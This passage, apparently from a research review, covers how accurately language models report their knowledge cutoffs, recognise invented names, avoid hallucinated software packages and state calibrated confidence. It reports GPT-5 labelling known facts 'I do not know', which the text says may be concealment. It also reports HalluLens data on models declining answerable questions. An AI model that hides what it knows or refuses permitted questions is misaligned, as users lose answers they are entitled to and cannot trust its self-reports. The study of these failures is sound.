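
Vendors state a cutoff date for seven of the remaining twelve models. The measured cutoff was earlier than the stated one for five of them, the same for Llama 3.1, and one month later for GPT-5.4-mini, which is within the method's error. GPT-5.5's measured cutoff was June 2025, compared with a stated December 2025. Claude Sonnet 5's was three months before its stated January 2026, even though Jia used Anthropic's more cautious "reliable knowledge" date for the comparison.

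The measure depends on how readily a model answers as well as on its knowledge, and changing the sampling randomness moved one model's date by four months. But an independent test agrees with the measure on at least one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jia's study puts the end of both Gemini 2.5 models' knowledge seven or eight months before the January 2025 date that Google states, and LLMLagBench places the last drop of Gemini 2.5 Flash in June 2024, seven months before Google's date.

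If the Halden model has a stated cutoff of June 2026 and a similar lag, its knowledge of a phone launched in February may be poor. A customer who trusted the stated date would assign a likelihood ratio of 17 to the model's denial that the phone exists, when the right figure could be close to 1.

### Why knowledge fades early and self-reports go wrong

Monthly scores on the Pęzik and colleagues leaderboard show that a model's knowledge can end gradually. GPT-5 scored 1.86 on questions from May 2024, 0.91 for July and 0.51 for September, its stated cutoff. It still scored 0.29 for November and 0.03 for December. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.5's training data runs to August 2025, but the model's score fell from 1.50 on questions from December 2024 to 0.14 for May 2025 and zero for June.

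The *Dated Data* findings explain part of this fade. Cheng and colleagues inspected open training data and showed that even a new crawl contains mostly older text, so few documents cover the last months before a cutoff. Extending this explanation to GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 is an inference, because their developers don't publish their training data.

The reasons for wrong self-reports are more speculative. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that training may make some models overly cautious about their knowledge, or that a model's assessment of itself may not match its data. Another possible explanation is that later models learned a wrong cutoff date from copied ChatGPT replies. September 2021 was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, and web text since late 2022 includes many copied replies that mention it. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B give that date, as does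 OpenChat 3.5, from a different developer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes gives it too. Neither LLMLagBench nor *Dated Data* tests this explanation.

When a model's self-reported cutoff matches the developer's stated date, the developer may have supplied it. Llama 3.3 70B gives December 2023, the same date Meta states, although its scores on news drop in September. If Meta did supply the date, the self-report has the same weakness as the stated cutoff and isn't independent evidence of what the model knows.

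### Claims to know single facts

A cutoff is a single date for a whole model, but users usually ask about something specific. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared, fact by fact, what models know with what they claim to know. Their test, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated US financial facts from 1999 to 2026.

FinDendro is designed to check backtests, in which researchers ask a model to "predict" past prices and compare its answers with what happened. A backtest doesn't measure forecasting ability if the model already knows the outcome. Researchers try to prevent this by relying on the vendor's stated cutoff, asking the model what it knows, or telling it to answer as of a past date. FinDendro tests all three methods.

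The facts are 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is the value published at the time, so later revisions don't count. For each number, the model chooses among four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. For US inflation in June 2023, the choices were 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, and 3.0% was correct.

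One prompt asks for the value. Another lists every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess, so the model picks a value and a claim about its knowledge in a single choice. Two more ask for a prediction, one with a past date and one without.

A model could score well without remembering anything, for example by repeating last month's figure. Doing so gives the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts, so the researchers left those out of the accuracy score. For the Federal Reserve, "unchanged" is right in 78% of months, so they calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged months and averaged the three. A model that always answers "unchanged" then gets only a third. The score covers the remaining 1,340 facts, on which pure guessing would get about 27%.

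| Model | Answers correctly | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't | Gap within periods (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% | 6 |

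GPT-5 understates what it knows, claiming to know 38% of the facts but scoring 76% for accuracy. Those figures slightly exaggerate the gap, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts, while accuracy was measured on only 1,340 of them. On those 1,340, the paper's figures imply that GPT-5 claims to know about 45%, which is still far below its accuracy. The two small Qwen models claim to know about 70% of the facts but do little better than guessing.

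The 61% is an average over two periods. GPT-5's measured knowledge ends in the third quarter of 2024. Among facts up to then that it says it doesn't know, it gets 75% right. It says it doesn't know practically all later facts, and gets 33% right, a little above chance. GPT-5's "I do not know" is therefore fairly accurate for late 2025 but not for 2015.

The claims do carry some information. The last column compares claimed and disclaimed facts from the same period, which removes the advantage a model gets from simply claiming older facts and disclaiming newer ones. The gap stays positive for the four larger models, at 8 to 39 points, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero only for Qwen3-8B.

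GPT-5's claims about whether it knows a fact within its knowledge window have modest likelihood ratios. Based on the paper's rounded figures, "I know" multiplies the odds that its answer is right by about 3, and "I do not know" multiplies the odds that it is wrong by about 2. Those ratios are useful for deciding which answers to check first, but they are much too small to establish that a model lacks a fact, which a backtest requires. If a researcher discarded every fact that GPT-5 claims to know, 46% of the facts in its window would remain, and GPT-5 would answer three quarters of those correctly.

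### When claims outlast knowledge

Qian and colleagues also measured where a model's knowledge ends and where its claims of knowledge end. They count knowledge as lasting through the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between chance and the model's 2015–2020 accuracy. They count claims as lasting through the last quarter for which the model claims knowledge at least half as often as it did for 2015–2020.

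| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported | Vendor-stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2024 Q3 | 2024 Q3 | Oct 2024 | Sept 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2024 Q3 | 2024 Q4 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | 2023 Q1 | 2023 Q2 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2021 Q2 | 2023 Q1 | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 |

GPT-5's knowledge ends near its stated cutoff, so that cutoff works well here. Llama 3.3 70B's claims of knowledge extend seven quarters past the point where its accuracy falls to chance. Making the rule stricter or looser changes that gap by at most one quarter between the two reported settings, but GPT-4o's gap grows from one quarter to six under the alternative rule.

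LLMLagBench found that Llama 3.3 70B answers news questions well until early 2023, nearly two years after its financial knowledge ends. Both results can be right, because newspapers and websites repeat the name of a murdered executive thousands of times, while few pages record the price of oil in a particular month. A measured cutoff therefore applies to one kind of fact in one model, and a model's knowledge of which phones exist may end at a different time from its knowledge of their prices. Llama claims to know financial figures up to about the time its news knowledge drops. Perhaps it judges whether it knows a figure by how familiar the period seems, though FinDendro can't show this.

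The kind of fact also affects how often a model claims to know it. GPT-5 picked the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. GPT-4o picked the right price 33% of the time and claimed to know 0%. Accuracy and claimed knowledge were much closer on Federal Reserve decisions for all four larger models. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know more economic figures (53%) than it got right (32%).

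When asked for Intel's closing price for January 2021, for example, GPT-5 chose "I do not know" but gave a best guess of 55.51 dollars, which was correct to the cent. GPT-5 appears to have concealed what it knew, though it may only have recognised a price that it could not have produced unaided, as many people can pick a capital city from a list of four but could not name it from memory. In that case, "I do not know" was partly true. The researchers warn that models' open-ended statements about what they know may differ from their choices among fixed options. A model can also narrow down the four values by extrapolating a trend, and the controls remove only the simplest version of that strategy.

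Other limits matter more for statements about existence. FinDendro covers one country and three kinds of monthly financial fact, and it samples one answer per prompt. The four larger models date from 2024 and 2025. The most important limit is that every question concerns something real. A wrong value given with "I know" is a confident error about a detail, and no question tests whether a model would deny that the company or index exists. The results suggest caution about a reply such as "I have no record of a Halden 5", because GPT-5 often said it didn't know facts that it could pick out, but they don't measure how often such a reply would be wrong.

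### Telling a model what day it is

The last FinDendro prompt adds an instruction such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023. Answer as you would on that date", then asks for a prediction of the June figure. The instruction cut the share of GPT-5 answers that claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, while accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. The share fell from 63% to 0% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 33% to 4% for GPT-4o, again with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed prior knowledge more often with the date (46%) than without it (37%).

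GPT-5 was instructed to give the answer it would have given in May 2023, when an honest forecaster would have said "I do not know the outcome." Its denials are therefore not dishonest, but they are not reliable evidence of ignorance either. Within its knowledge window, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its dated answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. After the window ended, its accuracy was 39%, and in a backtest the difference would have looked like forecasting skill.

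In other studies too, dates in a prompt changed what models said more easily than they removed knowledge. *ViAdminShift* cites an experiment in which researchers told models to assume an earlier cutoff. Models that didn't reason before answering held back facts with a causal link to a later event only about 19% of the time. Jia labelled real economic data from one period with dates from another. The false dates shifted the market outlooks of all six 2026-generation models towards the labelled period.

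Users rarely see an app's system prompt, and a date or cutoff written there could affect both the model's answers and its statements about its own knowledge. The GPT-4o exchange about Biden and Xi shows how small the change can be.

### Does a model know its own knowledge better than an outsider?

People have privileged access to some of their own mental states. A person can usually tell whether a name is on the tip of their tongue, while an observer can only guess. If models had similar access, their claims to know something would deserve special weight. Showing this would require that a model's claims predict its correct answers better than an outsider could from only the questions and some general facts about the model.

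OpenAI's stated cutoff date predicts which of GPT-5's answers are right better than GPT-5's own claims do. FinDendro finds that GPT-5's knowledge ends in the quarter that closes with September 2024, the stated cutoff. By the paper's rounded figures, a reader who expected GPT-5 to be right about everything up to that date and wrong about everything later would correctly sort about 82% of the 1,340 answers into right and wrong. Sorting them by GPT-5's own claims would be correct for only about 64%.

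That comparison favors the date because GPT-5 can correctly answer most questions about facts inside its window, so a reader who always expects success there will usually be right. The claims also do worse partly because GPT-5's threshold for claiming knowledge is so high that it disclaims hundreds of facts it can answer. Within the window, GPT-5 is still right 95% of the time on facts it claims to know and 75% of the time on facts it disclaims, a difference the date can't predict. A reader who used both the date and the claims would do better than with either alone.

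Even this extra information doesn't have to come from a model's access to its own knowledge. Federal Reserve decisions get far more coverage than one company's closing price, and a second model could use that difference to predict which questions GPT-5 would find easy. Qian and colleagues compare facts from the same period, which removes the effect of age but not the effects of prominence and type of fact. A fair test would give a second model the same questions, let it learn from a sample of GPT-5's past results, and compare its predictions with GPT-5's claims on the rest. FinDendro doesn't include that comparison, so its gaps of 8 to 39 points show that the claims are informative, but not that they draw on anything an outsider lacks. A model's statement that it has no record of the Halden 5 may give the customer little information beyond what the phone's launch date and the size of its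 maker already provide.

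## Tests with invented names

Every question in FinDendro was about something real, so the test could not detect when a model claims that something exists when it doesn't. Researchers measure this error by inventing plausible names, checking that nothing real has those names, and counting how often a model answers as if the things existed.

### How researchers make and check the names

*PhantomBench* contains 62,411 invented names, all assembled from pieces of real ones. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law. A program splices real words into new ones, such as "entermolecule" from "enteric" and "macromolecule", and uses them to replace half the words of a real term, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". The other 25,510 are names of events, places and creative works, which the program makes by attaching a rarer word to a common pattern, as in "Battle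 for Wagner".

The researchers searched Dolma, their corpus of 3.4 billion documents, for each name in four capitalisations. They discarded 31,001 of 109,573 candidates because the exact name appeared at least once. Two people rated a sample and found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones, though the invented events and titles sounded more generic.

Searching for an invented name and finding nothing doesn't prove that a model never saw it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which screens invented drug and disease names against medical databases, notes that nobody can guarantee a name is new to a model when developers keep their training text private. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) could check the training text directly because it tested the Pythia models, which were trained only on the Pile, a public dataset. Depending on the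 kind of name, the median invented name appeared there zero to two times and the median real name 112 to 1,989 times. Some invented names are therefore not entirely new to a model, but they are typically much rarer than real ones.

In *PhantomBench*, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labels whether each answer treats the name as real. Four people labeled 120 of the same answers, and the model's labels matched theirs at least as often as theirs matched one another's. *PhantomBench* counts an answer as abstention, which is a pass, if it denies that the thing exists, admits ignorance, asks for context or suggests a different name. A low error rate therefore doesn't show whether a model's answers admitted ignorance or denied that the thing exists. For a real phone released after the training cutoff, only the denial would be false.

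### Questions that take existence for granted

Six small open models took the whole test. On average, they treated 16.2% of the invented names as real when asked whether the thing exists, and 33.4% when asked what it is or means. Across all question types, the rate ran from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Another 17 models took parts of the test, and the newest of them did no better on meaning questions. These are false affirmation rates on a sample of 1,060 terms and 1,200 events, places and works:

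| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Events etc.: does it exist? | Events etc.: what is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (low reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 10.4% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
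| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 30.8% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in 2026, rejects nearly 94% of invented terms when asked "Does the term actually exist?" but explains about four in ten of them when the question presupposes that the term is real, as in "What does entermolecule chemistry mean?" One plausible reason is that people seldom ask what a term means unless it exists, so in the training text an explanation usually follows such a question.

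Asking when a term originated also presupposes that it exists, yet Gemini 3.6 Flash made false affirmations on only 14.1% of those questions, so presupposition can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B reverses the pattern, with false affirmations on 10.0% of existence questions and 1.4% of date questions. *PhantomBench* suggests that open-ended questions allow many plausible answers, whereas a date has to be specific. Some meanings are also easy to guess. "Levamisole dermatitis", for example, combines a real drug with a real skin condition, so a model can explain it without having seen the term.

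The customer's question about whether the Halden 5 has a headphone socket presupposes that the phone exists. Suppose a model affirms 90% of real pre-cutoff things however the question is put, and affirms invented terms at Gemini 3.6 Flash's rates. It would then be about 14 times as likely to affirm a real thing as an invented one when asked directly whether it exists, but about twice as likely when asked what it means. It is therefore better to ask directly whether a thing exists. However, whatever makes a model reject more invented names when asked directly may also make it reject more real ones that it has never seen.

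An answer that correctly rejects an invented name can still contain errors. *PhantomBench* found false claims in 17% of the 64 passing answers it examined. Asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no such well-known event, then described a 2017 incident in which a train derailment near Atlanta's airport briefly grounded a Delta plane. The paper marks that incident as made up. When a model says the Halden 5 doesn't exist and suggests another phone, the suggestion also needs checking.

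### Invented software packages

Models also invent names that nobody asked about. When a model writes code, some of the packages it names don't exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from a public registry.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models about 40,000 programming prompts each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. Spracklen and colleagues had run the same prompts on models from 2023 and 2024 and found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best current models are about level with the best of 2024, and DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model Churilov tested, now does about as well as the commercial ones.

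Small models that people run on their own computers still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 39% of the packages named by the smallest DeepSeek model were invented. For a larger DeepSeek model, the share ranged from 10% in JavaScript to 45% in Rust, a less common programming language.

These rates are not comparable with those in *PhantomBench*. A package rate is the share of invented names among all the packages a model mentions, most of which are well known. A programmer can use it to estimate the chance that a package the model names exists, which is 95% to 96% for Churilov's five models. It doesn't measure how the model would respond to an unfamiliar package that the programmer brought up.

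*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) included prompts that asked for code using a nonexistent package. Older models responded with code containing invented packages at nearly double their usual rate, although the researchers made far fewer attempts with these prompts.

These errors create a security risk because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to invent, and a programmer who trusts the model will install it. So far this seems uncommon. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 had appeared in the registries about six months later, and at least one of those contained malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that had contained malware until the registries removed it.

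Looking up a name is only a partial defence. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half the names invented by small local models already exist in the main Python registry, as lookalikes or low-quality packages that someone registered to occupy the name. Asking a second model is also unreliable, since all five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names.

Package studies also have to account for packages newer than their reference data. Churilov checked names against package lists from 2025. A later check against the live registries showed that 161 of the supposedly invented names belonged to packages that had existed when the models wrote them. The outdated lists had made real packages look invented, the same error an outdated model makes. Krishna and colleagues deliberately count a real package as hallucinated if it was first registered after the model's cutoff, because the model could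 only have guessed the name. This makes sense for studying guessing, but it puts real new packages in the same category as nonexistent ones.

### How models treat rare things

The most useful result in *PhantomBench* for judging denials comes from a comparison with real concepts. The researchers asked eight models the same kinds of question about concepts that appear in Dolma no more than 15 times and concepts that appear at least 500 times. Eight models, four question types and two groups of names gave 64 pairs of abstention rates.

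The abstention rate on invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate on rare real things, but only 0.31 with the rate on common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare things, for example by admitting ignorance or suggesting a similar name. On common things, they more often accepted that the thing existed but said the question didn't apply to it.

The comparison of rare and invented concepts in *PhantomBench* suggests how models would treat post-cutoff products, although it was not designed to test them. A concept with only a handful of mentions in the training text leaves little trace in the weights, and models respond to it much as they respond to an invented one. A phone launched after the cutoff is not mentioned at all, so a model should reject real post-cutoff phones about as often as invented ones. The likelihood ratio of a rejection would then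 be close to 1.

This inference could fail in several ways. Two rates can be perfectly correlated even if one is always half the other, so a correlation of 0.78 doesn't show that models reject rare and invented things equally often. Some of the correlation must come from cautious models rejecting more of everything, although that would also raise the correlation with common things, and that correlation is weak. Dolma is the training text of only one of the eight models, so a concept that is rare there may be less rare in the others' training text. Clues about a new phone may also have appeared before its launch.

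In *PhantomBench*, all seven open models compared gave slightly more false affirmations when an invented name more closely resembled a real one. Models may therefore accept "Halden 7", which is very similar to "Halden 4", more readily than "entermolecule chemistry".

### A perfect score for denying everything

A program that answered every question with "there is no such thing" would score perfectly on *PhantomBench*, but its denials would have a likelihood ratio of 1, because it would deny real things just as often as invented ones.

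No actual model is this extreme, but the three small models that did best on *PhantomBench* also tended to abstain more on common, real concepts. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured a similar trade-off in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests. They made 8,000 names by swapping words between the names of real species or between those of real medicines, and checked them against reference lists. They used language models to make up another 1,950 businesses, events and product brands, which they checked with a web search. A separate part of the test has short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, so a model that declines them is being too cautious.

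| Model | Treats invented names as real | Declines answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 83% | 1% |

Llama 3.1 8B scored very well in the first column, but it declined five in six questions that it should have been able to answer. The trade-off isn't strict, since Qwen2.5 14B did better than Claude 3 Sonnet on both measures. The two columns also measure different things, since a model can decline to say who played the flute on a particular song without denying that the song exists. These models are now old, but the difficulty remains. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a new family of open models, used HalluLens and found no improvement in short answers about real things. The developers still had no way to reduce those errors without making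 the models refuse too often.

A model can get a low error rate on invented names by repeating a stock phrase. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) compares two related models on the invented names in HalluLens. One treated 80% of the names as real. The other, LLaDA2.0-mini, treated 39% as real and rejected 1,215, and 564 of those rejections contained the words "As of now, there is no". The results don't show whether LLaDA2.0-mini is better at recognizing what it doesn't know or has only learned to refuse more often. If it used the same phrase about a real product launched last month, the denial would be false, and "as of now" would wrongly imply that its information was current.

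Bang and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for answers that conflict with the training text or the prompt, so they would not apply it to such a denial. In their example, a model with a September 2023 cutoff names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is wrong after the 2024 Paris games, but it agrees with what the model learned. By the same reasoning, a model that calls the Halden 4 the newest phone in its range is out of date, not hallucinating. The distinction helps developers, who need different remedies for the two problems, but a model can score well on a hallucination test and still deny that any new product exists.

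Some tests add real names as a control. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) includes real names that sound invented, such as Vanuatu, and obscure facts such as the capital of Nauru. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) pairs each invented mineral or river with a real one and compares how strongly the model favours "real" over "fictional" for each. It reports the results for real and invented names separately, because the gap between them can shrink either when a model rates inventions as more real or when it rates real things as less real. These controls expose a model that denies everything. They test for false denials of new things only if some of the real names postdate the training cutoff, unlike Vanuatu, which has had its name since 1980.

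### A test that includes real new names

Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) ran a small test comparing invented names of food supplements, cosmetic ingredients, employment laws and housing laws with real ones from before and after the models' cutoffs. The test appears in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, a study of AI agents that rank products and listings.

For each of these four fields, the researchers collected 25 real names in each of three age groups. The oldest group consists of well-known names such as retinol, with a median date of 1959. The names in the middle group first became public in 2023, before every model's cutoff, but have no Wikipedia articles. The newest names first became public between 1 February and 22 September 2026, after January 2026, the latest cutoff that any of the developers states. The researchers dated these newest names from sources such as regulatory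 notices, press releases and legislative records, and rejected any name with an earlier public mention. The invented names include "Arctic Cloudberry Ferment" and "Tiered Interview Sequencing Clause".

Eight models received only the names and scored how real each one seemed. The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real name scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

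| Model | Well-known names | Obscure names from 2023 | New names from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

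The models distinguish well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly but new names from invented ones only weakly, as the *PhantomBench* comparison suggested. The middle column shows that obscurity alone accounts for much of the drop in performance, because the names in it were public at least a year before any stated cutoff.

An AUC gives a rough likelihood ratio, assuming that the scores of real and invented names form bell curves of equal width, that the test has equal numbers of each, and that the model denies the existence of the lower-scoring half. An AUC of 0.70 then means that the model denies about 64% of invented names and 36% of real ones, a ratio of 1.8. An AUC of 0.56 gives a ratio of 1.2, and one of 0.99 a ratio of about 20. Someone who was 90% sure that something new exists would still be about 83% sure after a denial from the model with a ratio of 1.8. A model that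 denied only its lowest-scoring names would have a higher ratio but deny less often.

Even these modest figures may overstate what the models know. The researchers matched the style of the 2023 and 2026 names to each other, but a real law's name tends to follow a pattern, such as a state followed by "Act", and "Posting Syndication Log Item" does not. A model could use that difference without knowing anything about the law. Consistent with this, the AUC for new names was highest for employment law, at 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.8, and lower for supplements, at 0.65.

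In a separate check, Davidson and colleagues asked the same models directly whether the invented names were real. Most of the models called them fake in 62% to 95% of trials. The comparison with real names from 2026 shows that these answers depended little on telling real names from invented ones, so a test with only invented names would make the models' judgement look better than it is. The researchers conclude that distrusting every unfamiliar name is not a workable strategy.

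The test is small, and it covers ingredients and laws, not phones or software. It also measures scores rather than ordinary answers, so it does not show how often a model would flatly tell a user that a real ingredient from 2026 does not exist.

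## How stated confidence is elicited and scored

Davidson and colleagues collected a score for each name, which can be more informative than a yes or no. The Halden customer could likewise ask, "How sure are you that there is no such phone?" A reply of "95%" is useful if the model is right about 95% of the time when it gives that number. It is useful in a different way if the model tends to give higher numbers when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers testing for either property must first choose how to get a number out of the model, and that choice can change the result.

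### Ways of obtaining a confidence

| Method | What it gives for "there is no Halden 5" | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number in words | The model adds "95% sure" | Text only |
| Verbal hedge | The model writes "I don't think there is a Halden 5" | Text only |
| Token probability | The probability the model gave to "no" when it wrote the answer | Probabilities of words |
| Agreement among samples | Nine of ten fresh answers also deny the phone | Text only, but ten extra calls |
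| Separate judgement | A second prompt shows the denial and asks whether it is true | Text, or probabilities for a finer score |

The easiest way to elicit a model's confidence is to ask it to state a number, but most of the numbers models give are high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three open models on a set of training problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a stated confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was high for wrong answers too.

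A model's stated confidence also depends on how the prompt asks for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested three prompts on five small Qwen2.5 models. The first asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the second asked for a label between "certain" and "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The results barely correlated, at 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07 for the three pairs of prompts. About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 27% of those same questions. Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure should never have passed.

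Stronger models' stated confidence may depend less on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded a request for confidence but kept the answer fixed, the confidence stated by DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 changed by 4 to 8 points on average. These changes still moved 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold, so someone who checks only the answers below it would check different ones depending on the wording.

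Hedges such as "probably" need no extra request, but scoring them requires giving each one a numerical value. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) spaces its verbal categories evenly between 0 and 1, which is convenient but arbitrary. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, set each hedge's value separately for each model by measuring how often fresh answers to the same question agreed with the sentences containing that hedge.

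For GPT-5, a hedge's value was off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets. What "probably" means in an answer about trivia is therefore a poor guide to what it means in an answer about phones. For most of the 13 models, hedges ranked in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

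Token probabilities come from the model's own process of choosing words. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to each one it writes. Researchers usually combine them with an average that doesn't penalise long answers:

confidence = (P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token *n*))^(1/*n*)

Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording of an answer was, which can differ greatly from the chance that the answer is true. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct got 70% of a set of hard arithmetic problems right, while the probabilities of its final answers averaged nearly 100%. Once a model has written out faulty reasoning, the wrong result is almost certain to follow. Including the probabilities of the reasoning tokens usually gave better estimates. Developers of commercial models often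 don't release token probabilities, so outsiders can't always use this method.

Agreement among repeated samples can serve as a confidence score for any model, but it requires more calls. The simplest version counts how many fresh answers match the original. A more careful one, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. With ten samples, the count can take only eleven values, so the score is coarse. Agreement also can't reveal errors that all the samples share, such as the repeated wrong trivia answers described earlier.

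### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) popularized the idea of having a model judge its own answer. The researchers, at Anthropic, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any training as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse, because the models were biased against choosing it.

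For open questions there are no options to compare, so the researchers first had the model write an answer. A new prompt then showed the question with this proposed answer and offered two choices, (A) True and (B) False. The confidence, called P(True), is the share of probability that goes to "True":

P(True) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

This avoids a problem with ordinary token probabilities, which are split among "George Washington", "Washington" and every other correct wording. But with no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. Answers from smaller models were easier for a model to judge than its own, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

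Researchers still use the method. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), for example, reads P(True) from the probability of the letter "A". A tester without access to probabilities can ask the model to state P(True) as a number, but that number has the same problems as other stated confidence numbers.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before writing one. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and used the share that were right as the target for that question, so 20 right answers gave a target of about 67%. They trained the whole model, with an extra output for P(IK), to predict these targets. This training requires access to the weights, so only the developer of a closed model can do it.

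P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. When the trivia-trained model had to predict the missing last word of a passage, it gave low P(IK) to almost every passage, including those it could complete. Training on several kinds of task fixed this for those tasks. Questions about products launched after the cutoff also differ from the trivia, but Kadavath and colleagues didn't test them.

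"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each model was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflected more than the general difficulty of a question.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Whatever the method, each answer ends up with a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 and a result *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*,

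P(right, given that *c* = *p*) = *p*

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 80% to 90%. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

ECE depends on the number of bins. Ghosh and colleagues calculated an ECE of 0.050 for one measure with fifteen bins and 0.034 for the same data with ten. ECE also ignores the direction of the error, so *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence.

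The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and result, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the AUC from the tests with invented names, now applied to right and wrong answers:

AUROC = P(*c* of a right answer > *c* of a wrong answer) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

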